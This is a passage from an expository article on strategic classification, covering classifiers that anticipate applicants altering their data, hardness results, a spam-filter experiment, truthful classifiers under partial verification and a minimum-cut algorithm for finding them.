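That does no harm if creditworthiness depends on the score alone. But suppose that only feature 2 predicts repayment, and that half of all applicants are at (50, 1) and default while the other half are at (10, 5) and repay. A threshold on feature 2 makes no errors on unaltered records. Once applicants alter their records in response, every classifier has an error rate of 50 per cent. The same would happen if a lender collected hundreds of features, because the costs reduce them to one number, and any information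 that varies in a direction applicants can move at no cost is lost.

How much this matters depends on whether changes in the free directions really cost nothing. Hardt and colleagues describe their linear cost as letting agents raise each feature at its own price and lower it for free. But under their formula, lowering one feature also reduces the cost of raising another. This makes sense if an agent is moving money between accounts, but understating savings doesn't make a diploma cost an applicant less. Without this offset, going from (50, 1) to (10, 5) would cost 4, and a classifier could easily distinguish the two. The cost would then no longer be separable, so the threshold theorem would not cover it.

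### Finding the cut from data

Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 is a version of empirical risk minimization that accounts for how agents will respond. Its inputs are the labelled records and the functions c1 and c2.

For each record i, the algorithm computes t_i = c1(x_i) and then s_i, the highest value that c2 takes between t_i and t_i + 2. This is the most demanding cut that person i would still alter their data to reach. The algorithm also considers an infinite cut, which rejects everybody. For each candidate s, it counts the records whose label disagrees with the effective classifier, "accept if c1(x) ≥ s − 2", rather than with the published one. The designer publishes the candidate with the fewest disagreements. These m + 1 candidates are enough because the count can change only when the effective cut passes one of the records.

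For example, six past borrowers had true scores of 2, 3.5, 4.8, 5.3, 6.1 and 9, and only the last three repaid.

| Published cut | Effective cut | Errors among the six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 7.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 |
| none accepted | none accepted | 3 |

The lender publishes a cutoff of 7.3, or slightly less so that an applicant with a true score of 5.3 strictly gains by reaching it. The ideal cutoff was 7, so the lender will wrongly refuse future applicants with true scores between 5 and 5.3. This gap tends to shrink with more records.

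For a fixed target labelling, the guarantee holds once m is large enough that

2·√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this takes about 400,000 records, a cautious figure that comes from a worst-case proof. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the complexity of the correct labelling. Hardt and colleagues found this surprising, since their algorithm stays fast even when the labelling belongs to a class that is computationally intractable to learn from honest data. They attribute this to the agents' alterations, which "smooth out" the intractability. Once agents respond, the fine detail that makes such labellings hard to learn is of no use to the designer. The algorithm gets close to the strategic maximum, but that maximum may be poor.

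Sundaram and colleagues measure the collapse by the VC dimension, the largest number of agents that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way after the agents have responded. Under separable costs, this number is at most 2 for any class of classifiers, even if some agents want the negative label and agents differ in how much they care, provided nobody is indifferent. When everyone wants acceptance equally, it is 1, the same as for income cut-offs.

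A stronger version of the guarantee allows the same data to be reused for different classification tasks. A school might use one set of records to predict academic success and later to find good basketball players. If the possible labellings form a class that can be learned from a reasonable number of examples, a single sample can work for all of them at once, though richer classes require larger samples.

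### Several ways to alter the same data

Suppose an applicant can either doctor the form alone or hire a consultant to do it. Inflating income has a low cost and faking a credential has a high cost when the applicant works alone, and the reverse is true with a consultant. Each route has a separable cost, and the applicant takes the one with the lower cost, so the overall cost is the minimum of the two.

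Hardt and colleagues extend the threshold theorem to a minimum of k separable costs. The designer now needs k cuts, one for each route, and publishes a rule that accepts only reports that clear all of them. For two linear costs, the accepted region is the overlap of two half-planes. Agents get in if any one route costs them less than 2, so the effective classifier accepts people who come within reach by at least one route. (Anyone who implements the published pseudocode should note a slip here: it computes the errors as if agents had to qualify by every route, whereas the proof correctly uses "at least one".)

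The search is difficult because the algorithm tries every combination of cuts. With m records and k routes, there are m + 1 candidate cuts for each route, so the running time grows like m^k. For 1,000 records, two routes give about a million combinations and three give about a billion. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly.

In principle, this covers every cost function on a finite set of possible features, because any such function is a minimum of separable ones. The construction uses one separable cost for each pair (w, z), which equals the true cost of going from w to z and is prohibitively high for any other move. With N possible sets of features there are N² pairs, or about a million for a form with ten yes-or-no questions. If the cost is a metric, meaning that it behaves like a distance, the designer can use fewer separable costs by grouping nearby features around a few representatives.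 The number of separable costs then depends on the number of representatives, but the grouping introduces a small error in the costs.

The same growth appears when groups of people face different costs. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, give each of G groups its own separable cost function and look for a classifier that minimizes the error rate of the worst-off group. The lowest-cost accepted report can differ between groups, so the designer must track G numbers instead of one. Their algorithm's running time is exponential in G, which is tolerable for two or three groups.

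### Why general costs are hard

Hardt and colleagues suspect that the exponential growth in k is unavoidable, but they leave the question open. They prove that, for general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the population size. This is true even if the cost is a metric and the designer knows everyone's correct label, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

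The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a classification problem. The puzzle consists of m clauses, each offering three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution picks one option from every clause without contradicting itself. The corresponding population has a group of qualified agents for each pair of clauses and a group of unqualified agents for each option in each clause. Any alteration costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and agents are willing to make only those that cost 1.5.

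The designer wants to accept the qualified groups but can't accept their true features, because a huge unqualified group is close enough to copy them. The qualified groups can get in only by submitting intermediate reports. Each intermediate report represents two compatible options from two different clauses, and accepting it also lets in the two unqualified groups that represent those options.

The group sizes make this trade-off as tight as possible. Each qualified group has weight 2K, for some large number K. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of clauses, so admitting all the qualified groups gains K·m(m − 1). Each unqualified group has weight K·(m − 1 − 1/m), so admitting m of them loses K·(m(m − 1) − 1). The designer makes a net gain, of about K, only by admitting every qualified group and just m unqualified ones. That requires choosing one option from each clause without contradictions, which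 solves the puzzle. If no solution exists, the designer does best to reject everybody. An algorithm that could find the best classifier could therefore also solve 3SAT.

Designers who face hard problems often settle for local search. They start with some classifier, change the decision on one possible report at a time, and stop when no single change improves accuracy. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a standard class of local-search problems for which nobody expects a fast general method.

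Their proof uses the problem of splitting a network's points into two sides so that the links between the sides have as much total weight as possible. In the matching population, qualified agents represent links and unqualified agents represent points. Accepting a point's features also admits the agents for all its links. In a triangle whose three links each have weight 1, each link's qualified agents count for 2, and so do each point's unqualified agents. Accepting one point gains 4 and loses 2, and the net gain of 2 equals the weight of the links between the accepted point and the other two. Accepting a second point gains 2 and loses 2, and the weight between the two sides stays at 2. Improving the classifier is the same task as improving the split. The construction also gives a second, simpler proof that finding the best classifier overall is NP-hard.

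These results apply to populations constructed to be difficult and to a designer who may accept any set of reports. The theorem by Hardt and colleagues also requires the error to shrink as the population grows, so it doesn't settle whether a fast algorithm could always get within, say, 5 percentage points of the best.

Restricting the designer to simple classifiers can help a great deal. Suppose the cost of an alteration is the straight-line distance between the true and reported features. This cost is not separable, but if the designer uses a linear boundary, everyone within a distance of 2 crosses it, and the designer can compensate by moving the boundary outwards by 2. Every alteration has a cost, so no feature becomes useless. The applicants at (50, 1) and (10, 5) are about 40 units apart, which is too far for either to imitate the other. Sundaram and colleagues proved that learning is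 fast in this kind of setting if agents value acceptance equally and some linear rule makes no errors after they respond.

### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short user reviews, called tips, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the tips were spam. They used the 15 of the 60 available features that best separate spam from genuine tips, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

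Hardt and colleagues set the costs by hand and call the exact values "rather arbitrary". A spammer loses revenue by removing links, phone numbers or email addresses, so lowering any of those features costs 1 per unit. Gaining followers also costs 1 per unit, while adding words or capital letters costs only 0.1. They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the two classes and does not account for gaming.

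*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) explains why linear costs are fragile. In the two-feature example, suppose the lender weights feature 2 at 1.1 instead of 1. Swapping 10 units of feature 1 for 1 unit of feature 2 is still free for the applicant, but it now raises the published score by 0.1. If features can take any value, an applicant can repeat the swap until the score passes any cutoff.

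In the tests, the simulated spammers' true cost combined the linear cost with the squared distance between the old and new features, which made up 10 or 30 per cent of the total. The algorithm's assumed cost left out the distance term and used randomly distorted coefficients. Hardt and colleagues also varied the amount of gaming by scaling the costs up or down. They report that their algorithm beat the SVM even with a small amount of gaming and substantial errors in the assumed costs.

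A hybrid algorithm treats the SVM's own score as something costly to raise and mixes the SVM's weights into the assumed costs. It was more accurate than the original algorithm over a fairly wide range of settings. At one extreme, it is the SVM with its cut-off moved to allow for gaming.

Levanon and Rosenfeld later reran the experiment, with less favourable results. A classifier that ignored gaming was right 81 per cent of the time on unaltered tips and about 54 per cent once the spammers responded. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69 per cent when the distance term was close to zero, but fell quickly to 50 per cent, no better than chance, as that term grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, which trains a classifier directly on simulated responses, was about 80 per cent accurate whenever the distance term made up at least a fifth of the mixture.

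The rerun casts doubt on the claim of robustness, though the comparison is not quite even. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method trained on the true cost function, which a real designer may not know, and Podimata notes that the method has no theoretical guarantee. In both experiments, a computer calculated the spammers' best responses from costs the researchers chose, so the figures measure how well each method handles simulated spammers, not real ones.

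### Qualified applicants who have to pay

Even when the cost function is right and the designer makes no errors, some of the people the designer wants to accept bear a cost. In the two-feature example, the published cutoff is 7 and the effective one is 5, so every creditworthy applicant with a true score between 5 and 7 has to alter their data to get the loan, at a cost of up to 2. Applicants below 5 bear no cost because they don't alter their data, and they don't get the loan. Unlike a fee, which goes to the lender, the effort spent on altering a form may benefit nobody.

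In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues define a classifier's social burden as the average cost qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, raising the acceptance threshold to gain accuracy always increases this burden.

Suppose true scores in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A published cut of 5 costs qualified applicants nothing, but it admits everyone with a true score above 3, an error rate of 20 per cent. A cut of 6 halves the errors, at an average cost of 0.1 per qualified applicant. A cut of 7 removes the remaining errors and raises the average cost to 0.4. A lender who cares only about accuracy will choose 7, since in the model applicants bear the whole cost.

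## When truthful classifiers lose nothing

The published cutoff of 7 lets the lender accept exactly the applicants with true scores above 5, but it is not a truthful rule, because applicants between 5 and 7 have to inflate their scores to be accepted. In standard mechanism design, the revelation principle guarantees a truthful rule with the same results. For classifiers, that guarantee depends on which people can alter their data to look like which others.

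### From costs to a yes-or-no relation

When there are only two labels, all that matters about a manipulation cost is whether it is below the value of acceptance. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, therefore drop the costs and keep only the reporting structure, written x → y when x can be reported as y. In the lender's model, acceptance is worth 2, so x → y means that c(x, y) is below 2. Changes that cost 0.3 or 1.9 count as possible, and changes that cost 2.1 or 50 count as impossible. A truthful report has cost 0, so x → x always holds.

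*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) illustrates the translation with a small example. Pam offers Beth a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. Beth can judge it only by its appearance. With dyes and scents, Pam can make rotten produce look decent at a cost of 10 or fresh at a cost of 30, and decent produce look fresh at a cost of 10. Making produce look worse costs nothing. A sale is worth 20 to Pam, so rotten produce can pass for decent (rotten → decent) and decent produce for fresh (decent → fresh), but rotten produce cannot pass for fresh.

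The relation doesn't record how much qualified people spend to be accepted, so it can't be used to measure their burden. It is also no longer an exact substitute for costs if there are more than two labels or the classifier is randomized. For example, if a certain loan is worth 2 more than a refusal, a report that gives a half chance of a loan is worth only 1 more. An applicant would spend 1.5 to get the certain loan but not the half chance.

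Economists had studied such relations long before anyone applied them to classifiers. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) considered an agent whose available messages depend on the agent's true type. The subject became known as partial verification, because the designer can rule out some false reports but not all. In a standard example, a customer can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Green and Laffont found that the revelation principle holds when the message structure satisfies the nested range condition, which requires that whenever a can pass for b, a can also pass for everything b can pass for. According to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), the condition is necessary and sufficient.

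### Truthful and effective classifiers

Zhang and Conitzer's definition of a truthful classifier is short. A classifier f is truthful if, for every pair of feature sets x and y,

x → y implies f(x) ≥ f(y).

If f accepts y, it must also accept everyone who can pass for y. This requirement depends only on who can pass for whom, not on who looks better by some outside standard.

For any classifier f, the effective classifier f̂ accepts x exactly when there is some y with x → y and f(y) = 1. If f is truthful, f̂ and f are the same. An agent whom f accepts can report honestly, so f̂ accepts that agent too. Conversely, if f̂ accepts x, then x can pass for some y that f accepts, and truthfulness means that f also accepts x. The strategic loss of a truthful classifier therefore equals its error rate on honest data, so ordinary methods of counting errors work.

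### Accepting only the top report

Suppose there are three types, with x1 → x2 and x2 → x3 but not x1 → x3, and the designer should reject only x1. In Pam's case, x1 is a rotten crate, x2 is a decent one and x3 is a fresh one.

No truthful classifier gets all three labels right, because if it accepts x2, x1 agents can report x2 and be accepted too. A classifier that accepts only reports of x3 does get them right, since x2 agents will report x3 and x1 agents cannot. If Beth buys only crates that look fresh, Pam dyes the decent ones and leaves the rotten ones alone, so Beth buys exactly the crates she would choose if she knew their true condition. In the general pattern, Zhang and colleagues write, each type can look "a bit, but not much, better" than it is.

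Zhang and Conitzer use the same relation to show how badly ordinary ERM can perform. In their population, half the agents are x1 and should be rejected, half are x2 and should be accepted, and none are x3.

| Reports accepted | Truthful? | Errors on honest records | Errors after best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2, with or without x3 | No | 0% | 50% |
| x3 only | No | 50% | 0% |
| All | Yes | 50% | 50% |
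| None | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Once the honest records include both types, ERM picks a classifier that accepts x2 and rejects x1, because such a classifier makes no errors on them. Every x1 agent then reports x2, and the classifier does no better than chance. Collecting more records does not help. As with separable costs, the remedy is to count errors with f̂ in place of f. Accepting only x3 is then the best choice. Because the records contain no x3 agents, the designer needs to know the reporting structure as well as the data to discover this.

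The truthful rules in the table do no better than ERM. Randomizing them would not help here, because they would still have to accept x1 with at least as high a probability as x2.

### The transitivity theorem

A reporting structure is transitive if x → y and y → z imply x → z, which is equivalent to the nested range condition. The structure in the three-type example is not transitive. Zhang and Conitzer state that, for classifiers, the revelation principle holds if and only if the reporting structure is transitive. Each direction can be proved in a few lines.

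Suppose first that the structure is transitive, and let f be any classifier. The designer can publish f̂ instead, and we only need to check that f̂ is truthful. Take x → y, and suppose f̂ accepts y. Then y can pass for some z that f accepts. By transitivity, x can also pass for z, so f̂ accepts x. Therefore f̂ is truthful, and everyone can report honestly and receive the label they would have got by best-responding to f.

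If the structure is not transitive, there are three types with x → y and y → z but not x → z. A classifier f that accepts only reports of z will accept agents of type y, who can report z, and reject agents of type x, who cannot. A truthful classifier with the same results would have to accept reports of y and reject reports of x. But agents of type x could then be accepted by reporting y, so the classifier would not be truthful.

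The usual proof of the revelation principle has the designer play each agent's best strategy for them. For the rule that accepts only x3, this means treating a report of x2 as a report of x3. But x1 can report x2, and would then be accepted even though it cannot report x3. If the reporting structure is transitive, this problem does not arise, because x1 can already report x3 directly.

### Hiding, exaggerating and raising the cut

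Suppose loan applicants can leave a bad test score off a form but cannot invent a good one. Leaving out one item and then another has the same result as leaving out both at once, so the structure is transitive and the lender can consider only truthful rules without losing anything. Under a truthful rule, an applicant who shows the bad score must do at least as well as an otherwise identical applicant who leaves the space blank. No other rule could penalise the bad score, because the applicant would leave it out. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) shows similarly that when an agent proposes projects to a decision-maker and can conceal some of those available, a rule is truthful exactly when proposing more projects never makes the agent worse off.

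The theorem compares truthful rules only with other rules that face the same agents, so manipulation can still do harm. In an example from Zhang and Conitzer, bank customers can understate their savings by moving money to another account before the statement date, but cannot overstate them. This structure is also transitive. A bank offering a loan secured by savings wants customers with high balances, who have no reason to hide money. But if a charity wants to help only people with low savings, every richer customer can hide money to appear eligible. Every rule then performs badly, whether or not it is truthful.

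But truthful rules can be less accurate when people can exaggerate only a little. In the lender's example with the published cut of 7, an applicant with a true score of 4 can pass for 5.5, and one with 5.5 can pass for 7, but moving from 4 to 7 would cost 3, which is more than the loan is worth. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A truthful rule that accepts 7 must also accept 5.5, because applicants with 5.5 would otherwise claim 7. It must then accept 4 for the same reason, and so on down to 0. Understating a score is free, so a truthful rule that accepts any score must also accept all higher ones. The only truthful rules that do not use chance therefore accept everybody or nobody, and each is wrong about half the applicants, while the cut of 7 is wrong about none.

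Random acceptance makes this comparison less extreme. Suppose the probability of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6. Within that range, each extra point raises an applicant's expected payoff by 1 and costs 1 to fake, so nobody gains by lying. The error rate is 5 per cent, which is still worse than with the raised cut, but nobody has to alter their data.

Costs that rise with the size of a change tend to produce non-transitive structures, because an agent may be able to make each of two successive changes alone but not both together. Transitivity is more plausible when an agent's ability to make a kind of change doesn't depend on its size, as with leaving items off a form.

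A rule that relies on dye helps Beth only when a sale is worth between 10 and 30 to Pam. If it were worth less than 10, Pam would never dye anything, and Beth could trust what she saw. If it were worth more than 30, Pam would make any crate look fresh. The relation would then be transitive again, and a truthful rule would do as well as any other because no rule could tell the crates apart.

### Graded costs and the return of payments

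A fee alone sorts applicants by willingness to pay, which can favour the wrong people, but combining it with manipulation costs can do better. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) describes an insurer who wants to cover safe drivers and refuse risky ones, but sees only the result of a driving test. Insurance is worth 12 to a safe driver and 20 to a risky one.

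| | Cost of a "perfect" result | Cost of a "good" result | Cost of a "bad" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driver | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky driver | 30 | 15 | 0 |

If the insurer covers everyone with a "good" result, risky drivers put in effort worth 15 to get insurance worth 20. Covering only "perfect" results keeps them out, but safe drivers then put in effort worth 10 to look better than they are. The insurer can instead cover drivers with "good" results and charge them 6. A risky driver would have to give up 15 in effort and 6 in money, which is more than the insurance is worth. A safe driver pays the 6 and makes no special effort. The fee works because the effort reduces what a risky driver gains from insurance to 5, below the safe driver's 12. If a "good" result took no effort for anyone, the fee would fail, since risky drivers are willing to pay more for insurance than safe drivers.

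Kephart and Conitzer (2021) ask when a truthful rule can always replace a non-truthful one if misreporting has graded costs. They look for conditions on the costs alone that guarantee this for every set of outcomes, however much each type values them. The answer depends on what else must stay the same when the designer changes the rule. In the table, a and b are any two different types, x is any report, and honest reports have zero cost.

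| What must stay the same, besides each type's outcome | Condition on the costs |
|---|---|
| Payments (which may all be zero) | If b can report x at any finite cost, then c(a, b) ≥ c(a, x) |
| Each type's final utility | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) |
| Nothing else | The same inequality, or no chain of finite-cost reports leads from b to a |
| Payments and utilities | Every cost is zero or infinite, and the relation is transitive |

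The condition for fixed payments is severe. Suppose b wants the loan enough to bear any finite cost, while a would bear a cost of c(a, b) but not c(a, x). A lender who accepts only applicants who report x lends to b and keeps a out. If the lender switches to a truthful rule and accepts b's honest report, a will imitate b. Ruling this out, however much the applicants value the loan, requires that imitating b never cost a less than imitating x. Ordinary costs violate this requirement because a big lie costs more than a small one.

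When the designer can change payments, the condition is that manipulation costs satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from a to x costs no more than going by way of b. Costs that are distances satisfy it. The condition is enough because a truthful rule saves b the cost of imitating x, and the designer can collect that saving as a fee without making b worse off. Anyone who imitates b must then pay the fee on top of the manipulation cost.

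The lender's scores satisfy the triangle inequality, so the lender can replace the cutoff of 7 with a truthful scheme. The lender accepts every applicant who reports a score above 5 and charges 7 minus that score, or nothing if the score is 7 or higher. An applicant with a true score of 5.5 pays a fee of 1.5, the same amount that inflating the score to 7 would have cost. An applicant with a true score of 4.5 who claims 5.5 would spend 1 on manipulation and 1.5 on the fee, a total of 2.5 for a loan worth 2. Claiming a higher score lowers the fee but raises the manipulation cost by the same amount. Everyone reports honestly, the lender makes no errors, and the lender receives the money that applicants would have wasted on inflating their scores. However, the scheme has the same drawbacks as other fees, and the lender must also know how much money manipulation costs.

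If only the outcomes have to stay the same, the designer can also pay agents to admit to being a less desirable type. In the three-type example, the lender could give x1 agents the value of the loan in cash for reporting honestly. This works if x2 and x3 agents cannot pass for x1. Otherwise, they may claim the cash too, which is why the condition in the table depends on whether a chain leads back from b to a.

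### The search for the best rule

When the structure is transitive, the designer can search only among truthful rules. Without transitivity, the best rule may depend on misreporting, and Zhang and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard even with two outcomes and agents who all have the same preferences.

The proof starts from MinSAT, a logic problem. Given a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as few clauses as possible hold. The matching population has a qualified agent for each variable, an unqualified agent for each clause, and two neutral types for each variable, such as "A true" and "A false". The designer can accept or reject the neutral types without penalty.

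The agent for variable A can pass for either of two neutral types, "A true" and "A false". A clause agent can pass for any variable agent and for the neutral types that appear in its clause. Refusing one variable agent is worse for the designer than accepting all the clause agents. If the designer accepts the honest report of a variable agent, every clause agent copies it. The designer does better by accepting one neutral type for each variable. The variable agents then report those types, and a clause agent gets in only if its clause contains one of them. Choosing the neutral types means choosing which variables are true, and the number of unqualified clause agents who get in equals the number of clauses that are true. A fast method for finding the best classifier would therefore solve MinSAT, which is NP-hard.

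The best truthful classifier for this population is easy to find, but it accepts every clause agent. More generally, an efficient algorithm based on minimum cuts finds the best truthful classifier for any reporting structure, but if the structure isn't transitive, that classifier may be far from the best overall.

A related question is whether any rule can produce a given assignment of outcomes. Kephart and Conitzer (2015) credit Auletta and colleagues with showing that this is NP-complete with two outcomes, with or without payments. More outcomes can make the question easier. Kephart and Conitzer solve it quickly by matching outcomes to reports when costs are zero or infinite, there are no payments, and no two types are meant to share an outcome.

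Changing what counts as a report can save the revelation principle. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, treat the presentation of evidence as an action, separate from what the agent tells the designer. Roger Myerson's general 1982 version of the revelation principle then applies. In the three-type example, an agent would truthfully state "I am x2", and the designer would tell the agent to present the features of x3.

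This is reasonable if the action is retaking a test, but odd if it is falsifying a form. Kephart objects to such schemes on more practical grounds, because the designer still has to work out which evidence each type should present, and that search is the hard part.

### Truthfulness as a goal

For transitive structures, there is a strong case for replacing f with the truthful classifier f̂. Every agent then gets the label they would have received by best-responding to f, even if they would not have known how to do so. Zhang and Conitzer consider this an advantage for vulnerable communities, whose members often do not know that misreporting could help them or how to do it. They compare it to school admissions, where wealthier parents often know better how to use the system to their advantage. One drawback they mention is that encouraging people to reveal their true features can create privacy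 problems.

Without transitivity, the designer has to weigh that benefit against accuracy. Suppose that in the earlier population, half x1 and half x2, only 60 per cent of x2 agents know to report x3. The rule that accepts only x3 now makes errors on 20 per cent of all agents, all of them qualified people who told the truth. The rule that accepts everybody is truthful and refuses no qualified agent, but it misclassifies 50 per cent of agents. A lender who counts all errors equally would still accept only x3. A public body giving out a benefit might reasonably prefer to accept everybody if it thinks turning away an honest, eligible person is more than two and a half times as bad as paying someone ineligible.

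A truthful classifier also remains truthful if agents can imitate fewer types than the designer assumed, although a less cautious classifier might have been more accurate. The rule that accepts only x3 is more sensitive to this mistake, because it rejects every x2 agent if x2 cannot pass for x3.

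## Computing a truthful classifier

A truthful accept-or-reject rule amounts to a set of accepted types that includes every type able to pass for one of its members. With n types there can be up to 2^n such sets, so checking them one by one quickly becomes impractical as n grows. It is easy with four types, and an example of that size shows what a faster method must achieve.

### Two scores that applicants may hide

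Suppose a college accepts or rejects applicants based only on which of two test scores, A and B, they submit. Some applicants took both tests, some took one, and some took neither. Applicants can withhold a score but can't invent one. The college has accurate records of 152 past applicants.

| Scores held | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 30 |
| A only | 5 | 20 |
| B only | 25 | 10 |
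| Both | 12 | 40 |

ERM accepts only the applicants who show B alone, since no other group has a qualified majority. On the honest records, this rule makes 37 errors, refusing 27 qualified applicants and accepting 10 unqualified ones. Once the college publishes the rule, everyone with both scores hides A and is accepted. This removes 12 errors, because that group's qualified members are no longer refused, but adds 40 by accepting its unqualified members, so the total rises to 65.

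Holders of both scores can imitate everybody, and holders of one score can imitate people with neither, so only six rules are truthful.

| Groups accepted | Qualified refused | Unqualified accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both, A only | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Both, B only | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Both, A only, B only | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| All | 0 | 100 | 100 |

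The best truthful rule refuses everyone. Because hiding scores is transitive, no other rule, truthful or not, does better. Accepting the B-only group would save 15 errors, but applicants with both scores could then hide one and be accepted too, which would add 28. If the group with both scores had fewer than 27 unqualified applicants instead of 40, accepting both groups would have been best.

### Truthfulness as a cut through a network

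Zhang and colleagues find the best truthful rule without listing the candidates, by turning the task into a minimum-cut problem. This is a standard problem on a network of one-way links, each with a capacity. A cut divides the nodes into two sides, one containing a "source" and the other a "sink". Its capacity is the total capacity of the links that run from the source's side to the sink's side, and a minimum cut is one with the smallest capacity.

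For the college, each group is a node. The link from the source to a group has a capacity equal to the number of qualified members in the group, and the link from the group to the sink has a capacity equal to the number of unqualified members. The college accepts the groups on the source's side of the cut. Accepting a group cuts its link to the sink and makes an error on each unqualified member, while refusing it cuts its link from the source and makes an error on each qualified member. The capacity of the cut is therefore the total number of errors.

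To enforce truthfulness, the graph also has a link of infinite capacity from y to x wherever x can pass for y. Any cut that accepts y and rejects x severs that link and so has infinite capacity. The cuts with finite capacity are therefore exactly the truthful rules.

The capacity of the smallest cut equals the largest flow that the network can carry from source to sink, so we can check the answer by finding a flow of the same size. One such flow sends 10 units through "neither", 5 through "A only", 25 into "B only" and 12 into "both". From "B only", 10 units go straight to the sink and 15 cross the infinite link to "both", which then passes 27 units to the sink, within its limit of 40. All 52 units arrive, so no truthful rule can make fewer than 52 errors. In effect, the flow pairs every qualified applicant with a different unqualified one whom the college would also have to accept if it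 accepted the first.

With more than two outcomes, such as a refusal, a small loan and a large loan, the network needs one node for each type and outcome. Each type gets a column of nodes, from the worst outcome at the bottom to the best at the top:

1. An infinite link runs from the source to the bottom node of each column.
2. Each node links to the one above it, with a capacity equal to the designer's cost of giving that type the lower node's outcome. The top node links to the sink, with the cost of the best outcome as its capacity.
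3. Wherever x can pass for y, infinite links run sideways from each node in y's column to the node at the same level in x's.

Each type receives the highest outcome whose node is on the source's side. If y's small-loan node is on that side, the sideways link ensures that x's is too, so x gets at least as much as y.

A cut might cross the same column twice, in which case it matches no rule. We can repair it by moving every node below a column's highest source-side node to the source's side. This removes the extra crossings and adds none. No sideways link is cut, because x's highest source-side node was already at least as high as y's. Some smallest cut therefore always corresponds to a truthful rule, and its capacity is that rule's total cost.

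With n types and m outcomes, the network has mn + 2 nodes and at most mn² + (m + 1)n links. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the running time would grow as n^2.5 × m^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the usual alternative, a linear program, would take at least n^3.24 × m^1.5. They warned that methods for solving both minimum cuts and linear programs keep improving, and minimum cuts have since become faster to compute. *Almost-Optimal Approximation Algorithms for Global Minimum Cut in Directed Graphs* (2025) relies on a 2023 algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of links, or about mn² here. *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler algorithm, with C++ code, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. For an accept-or-reject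 rule that is about n², hardly more than the time needed to read a full list of which types can pass for which others.

The construction also adapts to graded manipulation costs if the sideways links connect nodes at different levels. If imitating y costs x as much as one step up in outcome is worth, each link runs from y's column to the node one level lower in x's. The method requires all types to rank the outcomes in the same order. When types rank three outcomes differently, finding the best truthful rule that doesn't use chance is NP-hard, even if each type has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it.

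Zhang and colleagues extend their results to some costs that are not a sum of separate costs for each type, such as an overhead that the lender pays if anybody gets a loan. The costs must be submodular: replacing any two assignments with one that gives each type the better of its two outcomes and one that gives each type the worse must not raise the total cost of the pair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a limit on university places meets this condition, but a hard limit does not, because two groups of students may each fit within it while the two groups combined exceed it.

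### When a lottery beats a fixed rule

Suppose every applicant values a refusal at 0, a small loan at 1 and a large loan at 2. Traders can repay only a small loan. Manufacturers need a large loan to buy a machine and would waste a small one, but refusing them does the lender no harm. Either type can pass for the other. A truthful rule that doesn't use randomness must give both types the same outcome, and any single outcome is wrong for one of them. But the lender can give traders a small loan and toss a coin to decide whether manufacturers get a large loan or nothing. Both options are worth 1 on average, so nobody gains by lying, and every outcome suits the applicant who receives it. In the original example, Zhang and colleagues make the wrong outcomes infinitely costly, so the gap between rules with and without randomness has no upper limit.

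The lottery works because, with manufacturers, a small loan is worse for the lender than either a refusal or a large loan. Zhang and colleagues prove that randomizing never helps if the designer's costs are convex in the agents' utility. Here, convexity would require a small loan to cost the lender no more than the average of a refusal and a large loan.

With only two outcomes there is no middle one, so costs are always convex. The proof for this case is short. Take any truthful rule that accepts x with probability f(x). Draw a single number r between 0 and 1, use it for all applicants, and accept those with f(x) ≥ r. Everyone's chance of acceptance is the same as before, and so is the expected number of errors. For each fixed r the rule is truthful, because if x can pass for y then f(x) ≥ f(y), and x clears the bar whenever y does. At least one value of r must do as well as the average.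 The college therefore cannot get below 52 errors with a lottery. (Random acceptance did help the lender whose applicants could inflate their scores, but only because inflation there had a graded cost.)

When costs are not convex, the designer can still use the minimum cut. For each type, the algorithm first replaces each outcome's cost with that of the lowest-cost lottery the agent values equally. For manufacturers, the cost of a small loan falls to zero, because the coin toss costs zero. The minimum cut then assigns a small loan to both types, and the last step converts the manufacturers' loan back into the coin toss. No type needs a lottery over more than two outcomes, and the running time grows at the same rate as before. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a college could openly toss coins over applicants.

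### Three ways to learn from incomplete forms

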